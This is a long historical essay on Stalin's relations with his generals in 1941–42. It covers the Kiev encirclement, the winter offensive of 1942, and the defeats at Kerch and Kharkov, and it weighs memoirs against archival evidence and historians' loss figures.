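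Рамазанов and Ігнатова, who give all four figures, say that the Red Army lost 700,544 men in the pocket. That cannot be right, because the ring held far fewer men. The number comes from a Russian statistical study of Soviet war losses and covers the whole operation, including the fighting west of the Dnieper and the battle of Uman. Many of those men were lost weeks before the September arguments.

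The German figure is also too broad, because it includes prisoners taken outside the pocket. About 133,000 came from the fighting around Gomel, north of the triangle, and another 24,000 from the bridgeheads at Kremenchug and Okuninovo. That leaves about 508,000 for the pocket itself, or 480,000 if one corps's prisoners are counted with the Kremenchug fighting, as in another version of the table. Even the lower number is more than the front believed it had inside the ring. The Germans may have counted militia, labourers and other men who were not on the front's books, and the front's staff, which was losing touch with its armies, may have undercounted its own men.

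Only about 21,000 men escaped, or 15,000 by another count. By the front's own data, more than 430,000 died, were captured or hid among the population. Рамазанов and Ігнатова report that many recent researchers put the number of prisoners at 350,000 to 400,000, which best fits the front's data. The lowest estimate, 222,000, comes from the Soviet official history. It would be true only if some 200,000 men had died or hidden in the villages in about ten days.

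German losses are also unclear. iiab.live's *Battle of Kiev (1941)*, a copy of an older encyclopedia article, gives a total of 61,239, but its breakdown of 12,728 killed, 46,480 wounded and 2,085 missing adds up to 61,293, so someone seems to have swapped two digits. A newer figure of 128,670 matches its breakdown of 26,856 killed, 96,796 wounded and 5,018 missing. It is about twice as large, probably because the two figures cover different armies or dates. Edele (2015), a review of David Stahel's book on the battle, cites the book's figure of over half a million German losses on the whole eastern front by the end of September. Kiev would account for roughly an eighth to a quarter of them.

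### What moved Stalin

The best evidence of Stalin's reasons is what he said to his commanders over the direct line. Рогатых (2020), in a study of these records, points out that a third party wrote the conversations down. They still show only the reasons Stalin chose to give subordinates he wanted to obey him. But they do establish that on 11 September Budyonny advised retreat and Stalin overrode him. The supposed quarrel with Zhukov on 29 July is not documented in this way.

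Stalin's most fully argued objection that evening was that there was no prepared line to fall back on. He made a finished line on the Psel a condition of leaving Kiev, so he probably meant it. The objection was also sound, because an army that stops on an open river bank with tanks behind it has gained little. But Stalin and his staff were partly to blame for the missing line. None of the tasks that Рамазанов and Ігнатова quote from the Stavka directive of 19 August concerns a line further back. Three weeks later, Stalin was asking for a new line that the Germans were about to leave him no time to build.

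Stalin also relied on Yeryomenko's counter-attack, which he included in his orders to Kirponos. The plan influenced his refusal, but by then he had little excuse for believing it would work. He had already reprimanded Yeryomenko for the failure of the earlier attack and told him to get his encircled troops out. One of Yeryomenko's tank divisions was down to 16 tanks and one of his brigades to 38. The Bryansk Front lost about 100,000 of its 260,000 men and 140 of its 260 tanks in the counter-attacks. These should be counted among the losses from holding Kiev, though none of the counts in the table includes them.

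His commanders' assurances influenced Stalin more in August than in September. For a month the defence bore out what Kirponos had told him on 8 August. Officers further down gave similar assurances. In an order to Vlasov, whose 37th Army had to remove the German bridgehead at Okuninovo, his superiors complained that the enemy was still there despite the forces available and Vlasov's "personal assurances". By 11 September, however, Stalin had Budyonny's telegram, so false optimism does not fully explain his refusal. Timoshenko's promise to hold Kiev came two days after the refusal, so it can explain only why Stalin did not reconsider.

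The economic and military reasons for holding the Dnieper are documented, but the political value of Kiev itself, the capital of Soviet Ukraine, is harder to prove. In its directive of 19 August, the Stavka warned that the Germans would use the land west of the river as a base for attacks on Kharkov, the northern Caucasus and the Donbas, the coal and steel region to the east. This was a good guess, since two days later Hitler ordered his army to put the Crimea, the Donets coalfield and the oil routes from the Caucasus ahead of Moscow. The words "at any cost" in the Stavka directive show how much Stalin wanted Kiev but not why. In Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin puts Kiev alongside Leningrad as a city to be kept whatever happened, but that comes from the disputed conversation of 29 July.

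Historians often add that Stalin wanted to impress Britain and the United States, whose help he needed. The motive is plausible. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from Moscow that reached Washington on 13 September, reported that the Soviet military was still telling the British General McFarlane nothing of real value about its forces or losses. McFarlane nevertheless knew that the Germans were across the Dnieper in strength, and doubted that Budyonny's armies could resist for long. Stalin had also told the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, that he would make no separate peace and would fight from east of the Volga if necessary. He was promising his allies that he would keep fighting, not that he would hold any particular city. The secrecy suggests that he cared about appearances, but nothing in the telegram connects that concern with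 Kiev.

### What a withdrawal could have saved

Stahel, in *Kiev 1941*, judges that Stalin's own role was "without a doubt the most important factor" in the outcome, and in his view the Germans could not have planned on it. Their advance from the north had a long, exposed eastern flank, their supplies were failing, and Soviet counter-attacks caused them several crises, so a victory on this scale was far from certain when Guderian set out. Stahel also writes that a series of generals, beginning with Zhukov in late July, had warned Stalin. Zhukov's warning is doubtful, but Stahel's judgement does not depend on it. Edele's main reservation is that the book covers the German side much better than the Soviet one, which matters here because how many men could have escaped depends on the state of the Soviet armies.

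A withdrawal in late July would probably have changed less than Zhukov's story implies. He says he proposed pulling the front back behind the Dnieper, but by the end of August most of it was already there, apart from the Kiev bridgehead, and the Germans surrounded it east of the river. Unless Stalin had later allowed a second retreat, the armies would have stood in the same triangle. Leaving Kiev would have freed troops for the reserve that the front never managed to form, but it would also have freed German troops. Hitler had complained in his directive of 19 July that the fortifications of Kiev and the Soviet 5th Army were tying down the northern wing of Army Group South. A retreat ordered on 29 July could not have rescued the two armies near Uman, which the Germans surrounded four days later.

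The best chance to retreat came in mid-August. On 19 August, when Stalin let the 5th Army withdraw across the Dnieper, Guderian had not reached the Desna and Kleist had no crossing over the Dnieper. The Germans took their bridgehead near Kremenchug only on 31 August, and Guderian's tanks did not reach Romny until 10 September. Infantry marching 25 to 30 kilometres a day can cover the 250 kilometres from Kiev to the Psel in eight to ten days. If Stalin had ordered a general retreat when the 5th Army began to move, most of the front, marching at night as the 5th Army did, could have left the triangle before the tanks arrived.

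Retreating from Kiev would have been hard. The front was short of vehicles, and the Soviet air force could not protect long columns on open roads. The 5th Army's retreat went wrong within days, though it had to cross two big rivers under pursuit, while most of the other armies had only smaller ones behind them. Leaving Kiev would also have let the Germans cross the Dnieper without a fight and brought them closer to Kharkov and the Donbas weeks earlier, leaving the Soviets less time to evacuate factories and people. Stalin would have had to order the retreat because of a forecast, though he and Shaposhnikov had just accepted that forecast.

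By 11 September the Germans were too close for a full escape. Guderian was already at Romny, and five days later the ring closed about 200 kilometres from Kiev. Men marching from the city at 30 kilometres a day would have covered 150 kilometres by then. Stalin doubted that the front could get all of its 667,000 men behind the Psel. Those in the east of the triangle, including headquarters and supply units, could still have got out. The rest would have reached a thin ring as organised armies rather than crowds, but the pocket held only 64 tanks, and the front had two rifles for every three men. German aircraft would also have hurt the retreat badly. Between 12 and 21 September a single air corps destroyed nearly 2,200 vehicles in the area and lost 17 aircraft. A retreat on 11 September might have saved a large part of the men, but probably not most of their guns and vehicles.

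After that, each day of waiting for Moscow added less to the losses but made the breakout harder to organise. While Kirponos waited two days for an answer to his request of 7 September, German infantry got between the two armies he wanted to pull back. Waiting for written confirmation of Timoshenko's order took roughly another day, by which time the ring had already closed. When the Soviet attack from outside neared Romny on 18 September, Guderian had two battalions and a few anti-aircraft guns there. An SS division arrived the next day and a panzer division attacked from the south. If the armies inside had begun their breakout on 16 September, the two attacks might have met while the town was still almost undefended.

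Stalin's refusal caused only part of the disaster, since the Germans would have attacked in Ukraine anyway, with better-led troops and control of the air. But he did not order a retreat in the weeks when it would have been easiest, or in the days from 4 September when it would still have been useful. The first decision probably lost more men, though the evidence against him is much stronger for the second, when his own commanders asked him in writing to retreat.

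### Whether the stand helped to save Moscow

Defenders of the stand argue that it drew German tanks away from Moscow and used up the last good weeks of the year. Soviet school textbooks taught a version of this, and Stahel quotes one that credits the defence of Leningrad, Kiev, Odessa and Smolensk with frustrating Hitler's plan for a "lightning war". He dismisses the books' ideology but thinks their view of 1941 is closer to the German files than many Western accounts are. He also gives strong evidence of wear on the German forces. By the end of August Guderian's leading corps had 86 working tanks, fewer than half of what one of its divisions had started with in June. Kleist's group began its September attack with 331 tanks, 53 per cent of its original strength. A review of Stahel's book in Armchair General quotes his observation that the pocket's continued resistance delayed the Germans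 further. The attack on Moscow, Operation Typhoon, began only around the start of October and stalled in the mud and cold.

Other historians doubt that the wear mattered so much. Edele recalls that Evan Mawdsley, a historian of the Soviet war effort, had objected to Stahel's previous book, which dated Germany's failure to the battle of Smolensk. Mawdsley pointed out that the Germans won two or three more overwhelming victories after Smolensk, at Kiev, at Vyazma and Bryansk, and near the Sea of Azov. In *Kiev 1941*, a hostile review of Stahel's book on the battle, Mercatante accuses him of reviving stale Cold War ideas to show that the invasion was doomed from the start. If Mercatante is right that Germany still had a real chance in the autumn, the loss of the Southwestern Front was even more dangerous for the Soviet Union, but the time won at Kiev was also worth more, so his objection does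 not settle whether the delay justified the loss.

Glantz makes a more damaging reply to the defenders. He argues that if Hitler had left Kiev alone and attacked Moscow in September, Army Group Centre would have met Soviet troops who had not worn themselves out in offensives near Smolensk, while more than 600,000 Soviet soldiers threatened its lengthening right flank. It would have reached Moscow after mid-October at best, as the rains began. Kunikov's Reviews (2012) adds that Soviet troops could have done far more harm to an advancing army than to entrenched Germans, and reports that Stahel himself thinks Hitler was right to deal with Kiev first. Zhukov made much the same case in his memoirs. On this view, Moscow would have been safer if the front at Kiev had been kept intact.

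Glantz's last argument is weaker. He says that the ten reserve armies that saved Moscow would have been available whenever the Germans attacked, but by his own account the Stavka fielded them in November and December, so they could hardly have stopped a German army that reached Moscow in October. His flank argument also depends on where the Southwestern Front stood. After a retreat to the Psel, it would have been further from the road to Moscow, though it would have survived and could still have attacked.

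The dates further weaken the defence of Stalin's refusal. Hitler turned Guderian south on 21 August, mainly for the coal, grain and oil, so the refusals of September came too late to have drawn him there, though they may have kept him there longer. At the end of August the German command was still considering stopping at the railway near Konotop and turning back towards Moscow. If Soviet troops had been leaving the triangle by then, Guderian might have gone back a week or two earlier. Army Group Centre would have had to wait for some of that time anyway, while its tanks were repaired and its infantry and supplies caught up. In exchange for that possible delay, the Stavka had to take troops from the central sector to fill the hole in Ukraine. In October the Germans encircled eight more Soviet armies on the road to Moscow.

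## The overruled warnings of January to June 1942

Eight months after the defeat at Kiev, Stalin lost two more large groups of troops, one on the Kerch peninsula in the Crimea and the other south of Kharkov. Before the Kharkov offensive, the General Staff warned him that his armies would be attacking out of a pocket, but he overruled them. If Kiev did teach him to heed such warnings, the effect was delayed.

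Stalin did trust Zhukov more by then. Zhukov took over the defence of Leningrad in September 1941, and the city held. In early October Stalin called him back because the Germans had broken through on the road to Moscow. As commander of the Western Front, Zhukov stopped them outside the capital, and on 5 December he began a counter-offensive, following a plan Stalin had approved a few days earlier. Zhukov ran the front harshly. Kudryashov's *On the way to Stalingrad* (2023) reports that on 3 November he had a division's commander and commissar shot in front of their men for breaking his orders on the defence of the town of Ruza. In mid-December Stalin let him extend the attacks as he proposed, but refused him the four extra armies he wanted for them.

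### The decision to attack everywhere

The victory at Moscow persuaded Stalin that the German army was close to collapse. In January 1942, according to *Hitler And Stalin*, another chapter of the US Army history, he launched an offensive with nine of the ten Soviet fronts. They were to surround German armies near Leningrad, west of Moscow and in southern Ukraine, and to free the Crimea. In the centre, Zhukov's Western Front and Ivan Konev's Kalinin Front were to meet at Vyazma, a railway junction 200 kilometres west of Moscow, behind most of Army Group Centre.

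Zhukov writes in his memoirs that he opposed the plan at a meeting of Politburo and Stavka members on the night of 5 January. He wanted to put everything into the centre, where the Germans were off balance, and to leave alone the flanks, where they had dug in. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran war production, added that there were not enough weapons and ammunition for attacks on every front. Stalin answered that they had to grind the Germans down quickly so that they could not attack in the spring. In Zhukov's account, Timoshenko had already told Stalin that he favoured attacking in the south-west, and two of Stalin's political lieutenants, Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenty Beria, dismissed Voznesensky's worries. Afterwards Shaposhnikov told Zhukov that he had argued for nothing because Stalin had already decided.

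Kudryashov checked this story and could not confirm it. The Politburo session of that date dealt only with appointments, and Zhukov was not there. The Kremlin visitors' log has no entries for Zhukov, Shaposhnikov or Voznesensky in January. Zhukov tells a similar story about March, in which he argued while Shaposhnikov sat silent. The log shows nine visits by Shaposhnikov and two by Zhukov that month, but none together.

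For January, however, the log is weaker evidence than it seems. Stalin can hardly have launched the largest Soviet offensive of the war so far without speaking to Shaposhnikov for a month, so he probably spoke to him outside that office, and he could have met Zhukov outside it too.

Even if Zhukov did object on 5 January, his objection came too late to change much. On 11 December the Stavka had told Timoshenko to plan a winter offensive in the south. The next day Stalin and Shaposhnikov gave Meretskov the same task near Leningrad. Glantz finds that from 17 December the Stavka was ordering attacks along almost the whole line.

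There is also better evidence that the generals supported the offensive than that they resisted it. Kudryashov finds from the Stavka's papers that most front commanders, including Zhukov, pressed for decisive attacks in 1942, and that many hoped to receive the reinforcements. Glantz likewise concludes that Stalin's main advisers, including Zhukov, accepted and encouraged the idea that pressure everywhere would make the German line give way somewhere. *The Change Of Seasons* calls the winter and spring offensives Stalin's "brainchildren", which understates the generals' part in them. Unless a record of Zhukov's objection turns up, it looks more likely that Stalin and his generals agreed in January 1942 than that he overruled them.

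The information that reached Stalin also encouraged him. In the first half of 1942 the fronts, the intelligence services and the General Staff all sent him exaggerated reports of German losses. In October Aleksandr Shcherbakov, the head of the Soviet news bureau, added up the official figures and warned him that they now came to an implausible 12 million men. The General Staff's total was almost 10 million. Kudryashov attributes the exaggeration to a system that adjusted itself to what Stalin wanted to hear. A general who doubted the offensive would have had to dispute his own side's figures.

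On 10 January Stalin sent every front and army a directive on how to attack. He told them to concentrate on one sector, form a shock group of three or four divisions in each army, and keep the artillery firing in support as the infantry advanced. Vasilevsky writes that the General Staff thought these instructions extremely important. Yet Stalin spread the Red Army's overall effort from Leningrad to the Black Sea.

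### Rzhev, Vyazma and the missed chance

The attack in the centre pushed the Germans further from Moscow, and on 15 January Hitler reluctantly agreed to a general withdrawal there, the first large one he had ordered in the war. But the two Soviet fronts never met at Vyazma. Konev's cavalry reached the road between Vyazma and Smolensk but could not cut it. The Germans counter-attacked on 29 January and within days cut off his 29th and 39th Armies from the rest of the front. They also trapped part of the 33rd Army, from Zhukov's front, near Vyazma. The fighting went on until 20 April. According to the Russian statistical study of war losses, the two fronts lost about 777,000 men, including some 272,000 dead, captured or missing.

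Several writers blame Zhukov for missing a chance to destroy the German Fourth Army in the first days of January. Günther Blumentritt, the army's former chief of staff, called it something like a miracle that Soviet cavalry failed to cut its only supply road near Yukhnov. Pavel Belov, who commanded the cavalry, complained in his memoirs that Zhukov ordered him on 3 January to turn away towards Mosalsk just when he could have taken Yukhnov.

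*On Objective and Subjective Facets of the Battle of Moscow*, by the Russian historian Aleksei Isaev, compares these memories with the General Staff's daily reports. Belov reached the Yukhnov area on 30 December, then made almost no progress for a week. On 7 January, short of ammunition, he went on the defensive. The Germans had moved a tank division to the town, and Soviet infantry did not take it until 5 March. On this evidence, Zhukov was steering his cavalry around a strongpoint that it could not capture.

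Isaev blames the wider failure mainly on a lack of means. The Western and Kalinin Fronts had about 1.06 million men against some 895,000 in the armies of Army Group Centre, a much smaller advantage than the Red Army had in its major victories of 1944. The Red Army was also short of shells, because the evacuated factories were only starting up again. Isaev writes that the Western Front's ammunition use halved after December, but he compares all of December with only the first twenty days of January. The shortage was still severe when measured per day, as the front fired about 47 per cent fewer medium mortar bombs and 40 per cent fewer shells from its divisional guns.

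These figures support the objection that Zhukov attributes to Voznesensky, but they support Zhukov's own proposal less clearly. Concentrating on the centre would have given the Soviet side better odds there, but Isaev argues that no amount of infantry could encircle an army group without large tank formations, which the Red Army did not yet have. Konev did send one strong group towards Vyazma, and the Germans cut it off. In May 1942 Colonel K. V. Vasilchenko of the General Staff made the same criticism of Zhukov's Western Front that Zhukov later made of Stalin. He reported that it had struck with splayed fingers, chasing several German groupings at once without the strength to destroy any of them.

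### A defensive plan with attacks in it

In the spring Shaposhnikov and Vasilevsky wanted the Red Army to stay on the defensive and build up reserves. According to Glantz, Stalin preferred another general offensive. After a long debate his advisers persuaded him that Hitler would attack Moscow again, and he agreed to defend there. But he insisted on attacks elsewhere to weaken the expected German blow, and chose Kharkov and the Crimea.

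Stalin deferred to his advisers on part of the question, but they were wrong about it too. Hitler had decided to attack in the south, towards the oil of the Caucasus, so the Soviet offensives ran into the region where the Germans were gathering troops and aircraft for the summer.

### Kerch: the commissar and the general

The first of the two defeats came on the Kerch peninsula, the eastern end of the Crimea. General Dmitry Kozlov's Crimean Front, with nearly 300,000 men, had been attacking there since February without breaking out. In March Stalin sent Lev Mekhlis as Stavka representative. Mekhlis was the army's chief political commissar and a deputy defence commissar, so he outranked Kozlov politically and could report to Stalin over his head. In April Stalin added a theatre command under Budyonny, whom he had removed from Ukraine in September 1941.

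Kozlov had more troops than he could deploy on a neck of land 16 kilometres wide. *Active Defense, South*, also from the US Army history, quotes Vasilevsky's figures of 347 Soviet tanks against 180 German ones and 3,577 guns and mortars against 2,472. The German commander, Erich von Manstein, considered his attack a gamble. The Soviets expected it and had put up placards telling the Germans they were waiting.

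Soviet accounts disagree about why the Crimean Front was so badly prepared. Vasilevsky writes that in late April the Stavka told Kozlov and Mekhlis to drop their offensive, organise a defence in depth and expect the main blow on their left, which is where it fell. But a later official history describes the front as ready to launch its own attack on the day the Germans struck. Sergei Shtemenko, who handled the Crimea at the General Staff, also writes that its troops were ready to attack in the north. Even if the Stavka did order the change, it had spent months demanding an offensive, and Vasilevsky had an interest in remembering that his own staff gave the right instructions.

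Manstein attacked in the south on 8 May with the support of an air corps, and his infantry advanced about ten kilometres that day. Mekhlis telegraphed Stalin to complain that Kozlov had ignored his advice to prepare for the attack. Stalin replied that Mekhlis was taking the comfortable but rotten position of an outside observer with no responsibility for the front. He added that Mekhlis was asking for a commander like Hindenburg, the German field marshal of the First World War, and that the Soviet Union had no Hindenburgs in reserve.

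On the morning of 10 May the Stavka ordered the front to retreat to the Turkish Wall, an old fortification about 30 kilometres west of the town of Kerch. Vasilevsky says that Kozlov and Mekhlis took 48 hours to act on the order and then organised the withdrawal badly. The Germans entered Kerch on 14 May. They counted 170,000 prisoners, and one Soviet account gives 176,000 men lost and 120,000 evacuated. Kudryashov cites 265,000 prisoners, which is hard to reconcile with the evacuation of 120,000 men from a force of under 300,000.

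No soldier is known to have given Stalin a clear warning about Kerch that he rejected. Stalin's mistake was sending a powerful political overseer to a front that already had a commander, then leaving both men in place while they quarrelled. Kozlov may well have been the removed general in Rokossovsky's story who had not dared to complain about a Stavka representative.

### Kharkov: Timoshenko against the General Staff

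The winter offensive had left Soviet troops holding a deep bulge in the German line south of Kharkov, across the Donets near Izyum. The Germans kept the towns at its two corners, Balakleya and Slavyansk. Isaev notes that they held "corner posts" like these at many Soviet breakthroughs that winter, which kept the base of each breakthrough narrow and made it easier to cut off the troops inside.

On 22 March Timoshenko, still in command in the south-west, proposed an offensive from the bulge to the Dnieper and beyond. He asked for 34 rifle divisions, 28 tank brigades and 756 aircraft. Five days later he came to Moscow with Khrushchev and Bagramyan, now his chief of staff, to defend the plan. By Bagramyan's account, Shaposhnikov had already persuaded Stalin that the plan was too big. Stalin said he had only a few dozen divisions in reserve for the whole country, and limited the operation to Kharkov.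 On 30 March he accepted a version that needed ten divisions and 26 tank brigades from the reserve.

Timoshenko's detailed plan of 10 April called for the main attack to come out of the bulge towards Kharkov and a second to come from the north-east. Vasilevsky writes that Shaposhnikov pointed out the danger of attacking from such a pocket, but that Timoshenko assured Stalin of complete success. Stalin then told the General Staff to treat the operation as the theatre command's affair and not to interfere. Kirill Moskalenko, one of the army commanders, also thought the Stavka was wrong to approve the plan, but he attributed the approval to the insistence of Timoshenko's headquarters. Stalin had wanted an attack since the winter, and he sided with the soldiers who proposed one over those who advised him to wait.

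Stalin wanted to believe Timoshenko, but he also had reasons to. In November 1941 Timoshenko's troops had retaken Rostov, one of the first serious German defeats of the war. Timoshenko had also come to favor leaving Kiev while Shaposhnikov still opposed it, at least officially. Trusting the commander on the spot would have saved men at Kiev, but at Kharkov it meant trusting Timoshenko, who was wrong.

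The attack began on 12 May, and by evening Soviet tanks were within 18 kilometres of Kharkov from the north-east. Some Russian authors suspect that the Germans had captured the plans in April, when they shot down General Aleksandr Samokhin's aircraft and took him prisoner. Kudryashov reports that Soviet investigators could not prove that Samokhin had revealed anything. The German reaction also counts against the theory, since Hitler and Halder had dismissed reports of a coming attack on Kharkov, and the local German command thought its Sixth Army was fighting for survival.

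Timoshenko had 269 tanks waiting to exploit the breakthrough. According to several Soviet histories, he should have sent them in on 14 May. Their explanations for the delay include false reports of German armour near Zmiyev, indecision and bad staff work. He committed the tanks on 17 May, the same morning that Kleist, whose tanks had closed the southern half of the ring at Kiev, attacked the bulge from the south. The Germans had been planning to cut it off since March. Their air force, reinforced with squadrons from the Crimea, supported the attack, and the Soviet 9th Army, which guarded that side, collapsed within a day.

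### Who asked Stalin to stop

Stalin now had to decide whether to stop the offensive and turn his tanks south against Kleist. Soviet accounts of this decision depended on who was in power. Histories left out the battle while Stalin lived. Under Khrushchev, writers used it as evidence against Stalin, and in the late 1960s, after Khrushchev's fall, they used it as evidence against Khrushchev.

Khrushchev told the party congress in 1956 that he had seen the danger and telephoned Moscow on 18 May to propose a halt. By his account, Vasilevsky would not take the request to Stalin. When Khrushchev rang Stalin directly, Stalin would not come to the telephone and had Malenkov reply that everything should stay as it was. An official history published while Khrushchev was in power repeats that he proposed a halt and that the Stavka insisted on its orders.

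Vasilevsky remembered the call too, on 18 or 19 May. But he says he had already tried to get Stalin to stop the offensive, and had failed because Timoshenko's council kept reporting that it could go on attacking and also beat off the Germans. He told Khrushchev he could not go back to Stalin with a proposal that contradicted the council's own reports. Bagramyan writes that he wanted to halt the offensive on the night of 17 May, could not persuade Timoshenko, and appealed to Stalin through Khrushchev. Stalin declined to reverse Timoshenko's decision. Zhukov denied that the council had sent Stalin alarming reports, and claimed to have been in the room when Stalin spoke to the council by telephone.

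These versions conflict less than the men who told them wished. Khrushchev probably did make his call, since Vasilevsky, who had no reason to help him, confirms it. But Khrushchev left out that Timoshenko, his colleague on the council, was telling Stalin the opposite. Vasilevsky, Bagramyan and Zhukov all imply or say that the council's formal advice was to continue. If so, Stalin followed a marshal's firm assurance over a politician's worried call. The General Staff's advice to stop should have counted for more with him, because it came from men who had doubted the plan before it went wrong. However, Vasilevsky is the main source for how firmly they gave it.

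Timoshenko finally stopped the offensive on the evening of 19 May, when the open end of the bulge was about 24 kilometres wide. After his order the Germans no longer feared for Kharkov, and that night Hitler and the army group commander, Fedor von Bock, agreed to close the bulge completely. The two German forces met on 22 May, trapping the Soviet 6th and 57th Armies, a mobile group under General Leonid Bobkin and what remained of the 9th Army. Their attempts to break out failed, and the battle ended on 28 May.

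The Germans counted 240,000 prisoners and more than 1,200 tanks, and Glantz gives a Soviet loss of over 270,000 killed or captured. Kudryashov adds the 240,000 to the 270,000, but figures for permanent losses normally include prisoners, so his total nearly doubles the Soviet loss.

### What Stalin wrote afterwards

On 23 May, the day after the ring closed, Stalin cabled Molotov, who was in London negotiating with the British. *Plain and Simple* (2019), a post on the blog Tank Archives, translates the message. Stalin reported no big changes at the front, said that the offensive near Kharkov had "stalled" and that the Kerch peninsula "had to be abandoned", and asked for more British fighters and tanks. He did not mention an encirclement. He may not yet have known how bad the situation was, or may not have wanted Molotov to know.

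Four days later, in an angry message of 27 May to Timoshenko, Khrushchev and Bagramyan, Stalin (1942) complained that they kept asking for weapons, new divisions and tank units. He wrote that he had no new divisions fit to fight, and that throwing untrained ones into battle would only give the enemy an easy victory. He asked whether it was not time they learned to fight with little bloodshed, as the Germans did, and told them to win by skill and not by numbers. Refusing to send untrained troops into a lost battle was sensible, but he wrote as though the battle had been entirely their idea, when he had approved the plan over Shaposhnikov's warning.

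On 4 June the Stavka sent the army's senior commanders a directive on Kerch. It accused Kozlov, Mekhlis and their staff of failing to understand modern war, since they had packed their divisions close to the front line with too little behind them. It also accused them of commanding through paperwork and holding long council meetings while the front was breaking, and called their two-day delay in retreating to the Turkish Wall fatal. Stalin demoted Kozlov and Mekhlis, and removed Mekhlis as deputy defence commissar and head of the army's political directorate.

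Much of this criticism was fair, and Kudryashov finds many sound judgements in the Stavka's directives on the defeats of that spring. The charge of delay was only partly fair, because the Stavka gave the order on the morning of 10 May and a German motorised brigade had crossed the wall by that evening. The directive also left out that the divisions stood so far forward partly because Moscow had demanded months of attacks, and that Stalin himself had sent Mekhlis to the Crimea. Kudryashov asks why Stalin, with all his power, did not correct such mistakes while there was still time and instead looked for people to blame afterwards.

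Stalin gave his longest judgement on Kharkov in a letter of 26 June to the council of the Southwestern Front. He removed Bagramyan as chief of staff and compared the disaster, in which he said 18 to 20 divisions were lost, with Russia's defeat in East Prussia in 1914. He blamed the whole council as well as Bagramyan, above all Timoshenko and Khrushchev. He warned that if the country learned the full extent of the loss, it would deal with them very harshly.

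Nothing in the letter suggests that he blamed himself. He wrote that the front had thrown away a Kharkov operation that was already half won, so he still thought it had been right to attack, and he did not mention that the General Staff had advised against it. He also complained that Bagramyan had failed even to keep the Stavka honestly informed. This tends to confirm that the council's reports had been reassuring, because he wrote it years before the memoirists began to dispute the point. But he had a motive for saying that others had misled him.

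Stalin's punishments were milder than in 1941, when he had Pavlov shot. Kozlov was not executed, Bagramyan was moved to the post of chief of staff of an army, and Timoshenko and Khrushchev stayed at their front for the time being. In the same month Stalin made Vasilevsky, who by his own account had twice asked him to stop the offensive, chief of the General Staff.

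## New advisers and the Stalingrad plan, June to November 1942

Vasilevsky already knew the job when he became chief of the General Staff in June 1942. He had stood in several times for the ailing Shaposhnikov, and he had stayed in Moscow in the autumn of 1941 when most of the government left. Like Shaposhnikov, he had once been a tsarist officer. In *Desenlace en Stalingrado (I)*, a history of the Stalingrad counter-offensive written with Jonathan House, Glantz (2022) ranks him second only to Zhukov in Stalin's confidence. According to *The Change Of Seasons*, Shaposhnikov was charming and a gifted theorist but did not stand up to Stalin, whereas Vasilevsky could defend his views to him. Vasilevsky's record by then was less impressive, since he had lost both of the arguments he claimed to have had with Stalin, over Kiev and Kharkov.

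The new chief could not prevent another disaster. On 19 June Soviet intelligence obtained German documents on the first phase of the summer offensive. Morozov (2023) points out in *Сталинград в стратегических замыслах военно-политического руководства СССР и Германии в 1942–1943 гг* that the Soviet command nevertheless kept to its plans to attack, so its armies were deployed for an offensive when the Germans struck on 28 June. By 24 July the Germans had broken the main forces of two Soviet fronts and held crossings over the lower Don, from which they could advance to the Caucasus.

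Stalin did accept a bold proposal from his soldiers that month. Pavel Bodin, a General Staff officer serving as acting chief of staff of the new Stalingrad Front, judged that the Germans were aiming mainly at the Caucasus and had left their flank open to attack. The front's command wanted to move two armies forward to better ground along the river Chir, and the Stavka agreed. Morozov's own hypothesis is that this move upset the German plan, because Hitler had to send the Sixth Army seven more divisions and then turn the Fourth Panzer Army back from the Caucasus towards Stalingrad. But the proposal suited Stalin, who had wanted to attack all year, so his approval is weak evidence that he had begun to defer to his generals.

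### Order 227 and the officers' orders

On 28 July Stalin issued Order No. 227, known by its slogan, "Not a step back". He wrote that people in the rear were losing faith in an army that was running away to the east. He told commanders to shoot panic-mongers and cowards on the spot and to form penal battalions on the German model.

Most Russian historians approve of the order, but Kudryashov calls it unnecessary and harmful. Commanders could already shoot men on the spot, and blocking detachments, which stood behind the line to stop unauthorised retreats, had existed since August 1941. He finds no convincing evidence that desertion or panic surged in the summer of 1942, or that discipline noticeably improved after the order. Troops kept giving up positions. He also argues that the order let bullying officers blame subordinates for their own mistakes. Nobody has established how many men their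 commanders shot under it. His case against its usefulness is strong but incomplete, because the lack of research he complains of makes it as hard to rule out an effect as to prove one.

The next day the Soviet government created three decorations for officers only, named after Alexander Suvorov, Mikhail Kutuzov and Alexander Nevsky, Russian commanders of earlier centuries. Officers could win the Order of Kutuzov for a well-prepared plan that led to a serious enemy defeat. The word "officer", which the revolution had replaced with "commander", became acceptable again. Newspapers began to praise the victories of the old Russian army.

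In the same week, Stalin threatened the army and flattered its officers to make it hold its ground. Neither measure gave front commanders the freedom to retreat in time, which Kirponos had needed at Kiev. But the threat no longer applied equally to all ranks. Kudryashov thinks Stalin was shifting the blame for the defeats onto ordinary soldiers, while Glantz observes that senior commanders who lost battles in 1942 usually escaped the savage punishments of the purge and the first months of war. The generals responsible for the defeats at Kerch and Kharkov had not been executed, though soldiers who fled from the same battles risked being shot.

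### Old friends and new commanders

In late summer the party newspaper *Pravda*, which rarely printed plays, published *The Front* by Alexander Korneichuk. In the play, a front commander, Gorlov, still fights as he did in the Civil War and surrounds himself with yes-men. Ognev, a young army commander who understands modern warfare, replaces him at the end. One character explains that Stalin wants talented young generals promoted more boldly. Korneichuk later told the British journalist Alexander Werth that Stalin had given him the general idea of the plot. Shtemenko, then one of the younger men at the General Staff, recalled that they read the play as party policy.

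Readers could easily have recognised Voroshilov and Budyonny, Stalin's friends from the Civil War, in Gorlov. Budyonny was leaving active command. On 6 September Voroshilov became commander-in-chief of the partisan movement, a grand title that did not include command of a front. Mekhlis had already lost his main posts after Kerch. But Stalin did not remove everyone he knew from the Civil War. Yeryomenko had belonged to the same circle of cavalrymen, and in August and September he was commanding the defence of Stalingrad with Khrushchev as his political member.

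Nikolai Vatutin, who was about forty and had been Vasilevsky's deputy, was among the men who rose. According to a story about his first front command, he proposed himself for the post and Stalin agreed on impulse. Stalin also gave Rokossovsky the Bryansk Front in July and the Don Front in the autumn.

Stalin showed trust in some of the young generals he promoted by giving them more access to him and more authority. Hitler also promoted young men, but he did so because he had come to distrust almost all his generals, so promotion alone was not a sign of trust. On 24 September he dismissed Halder, his army chief of staff, and soon afterwards put his own adjutant, Rudolf Schmundt, in charge of officers' careers, telling him to promote young men with battle experience. Hitler now had stenographers take down every word he exchanged with his generals.

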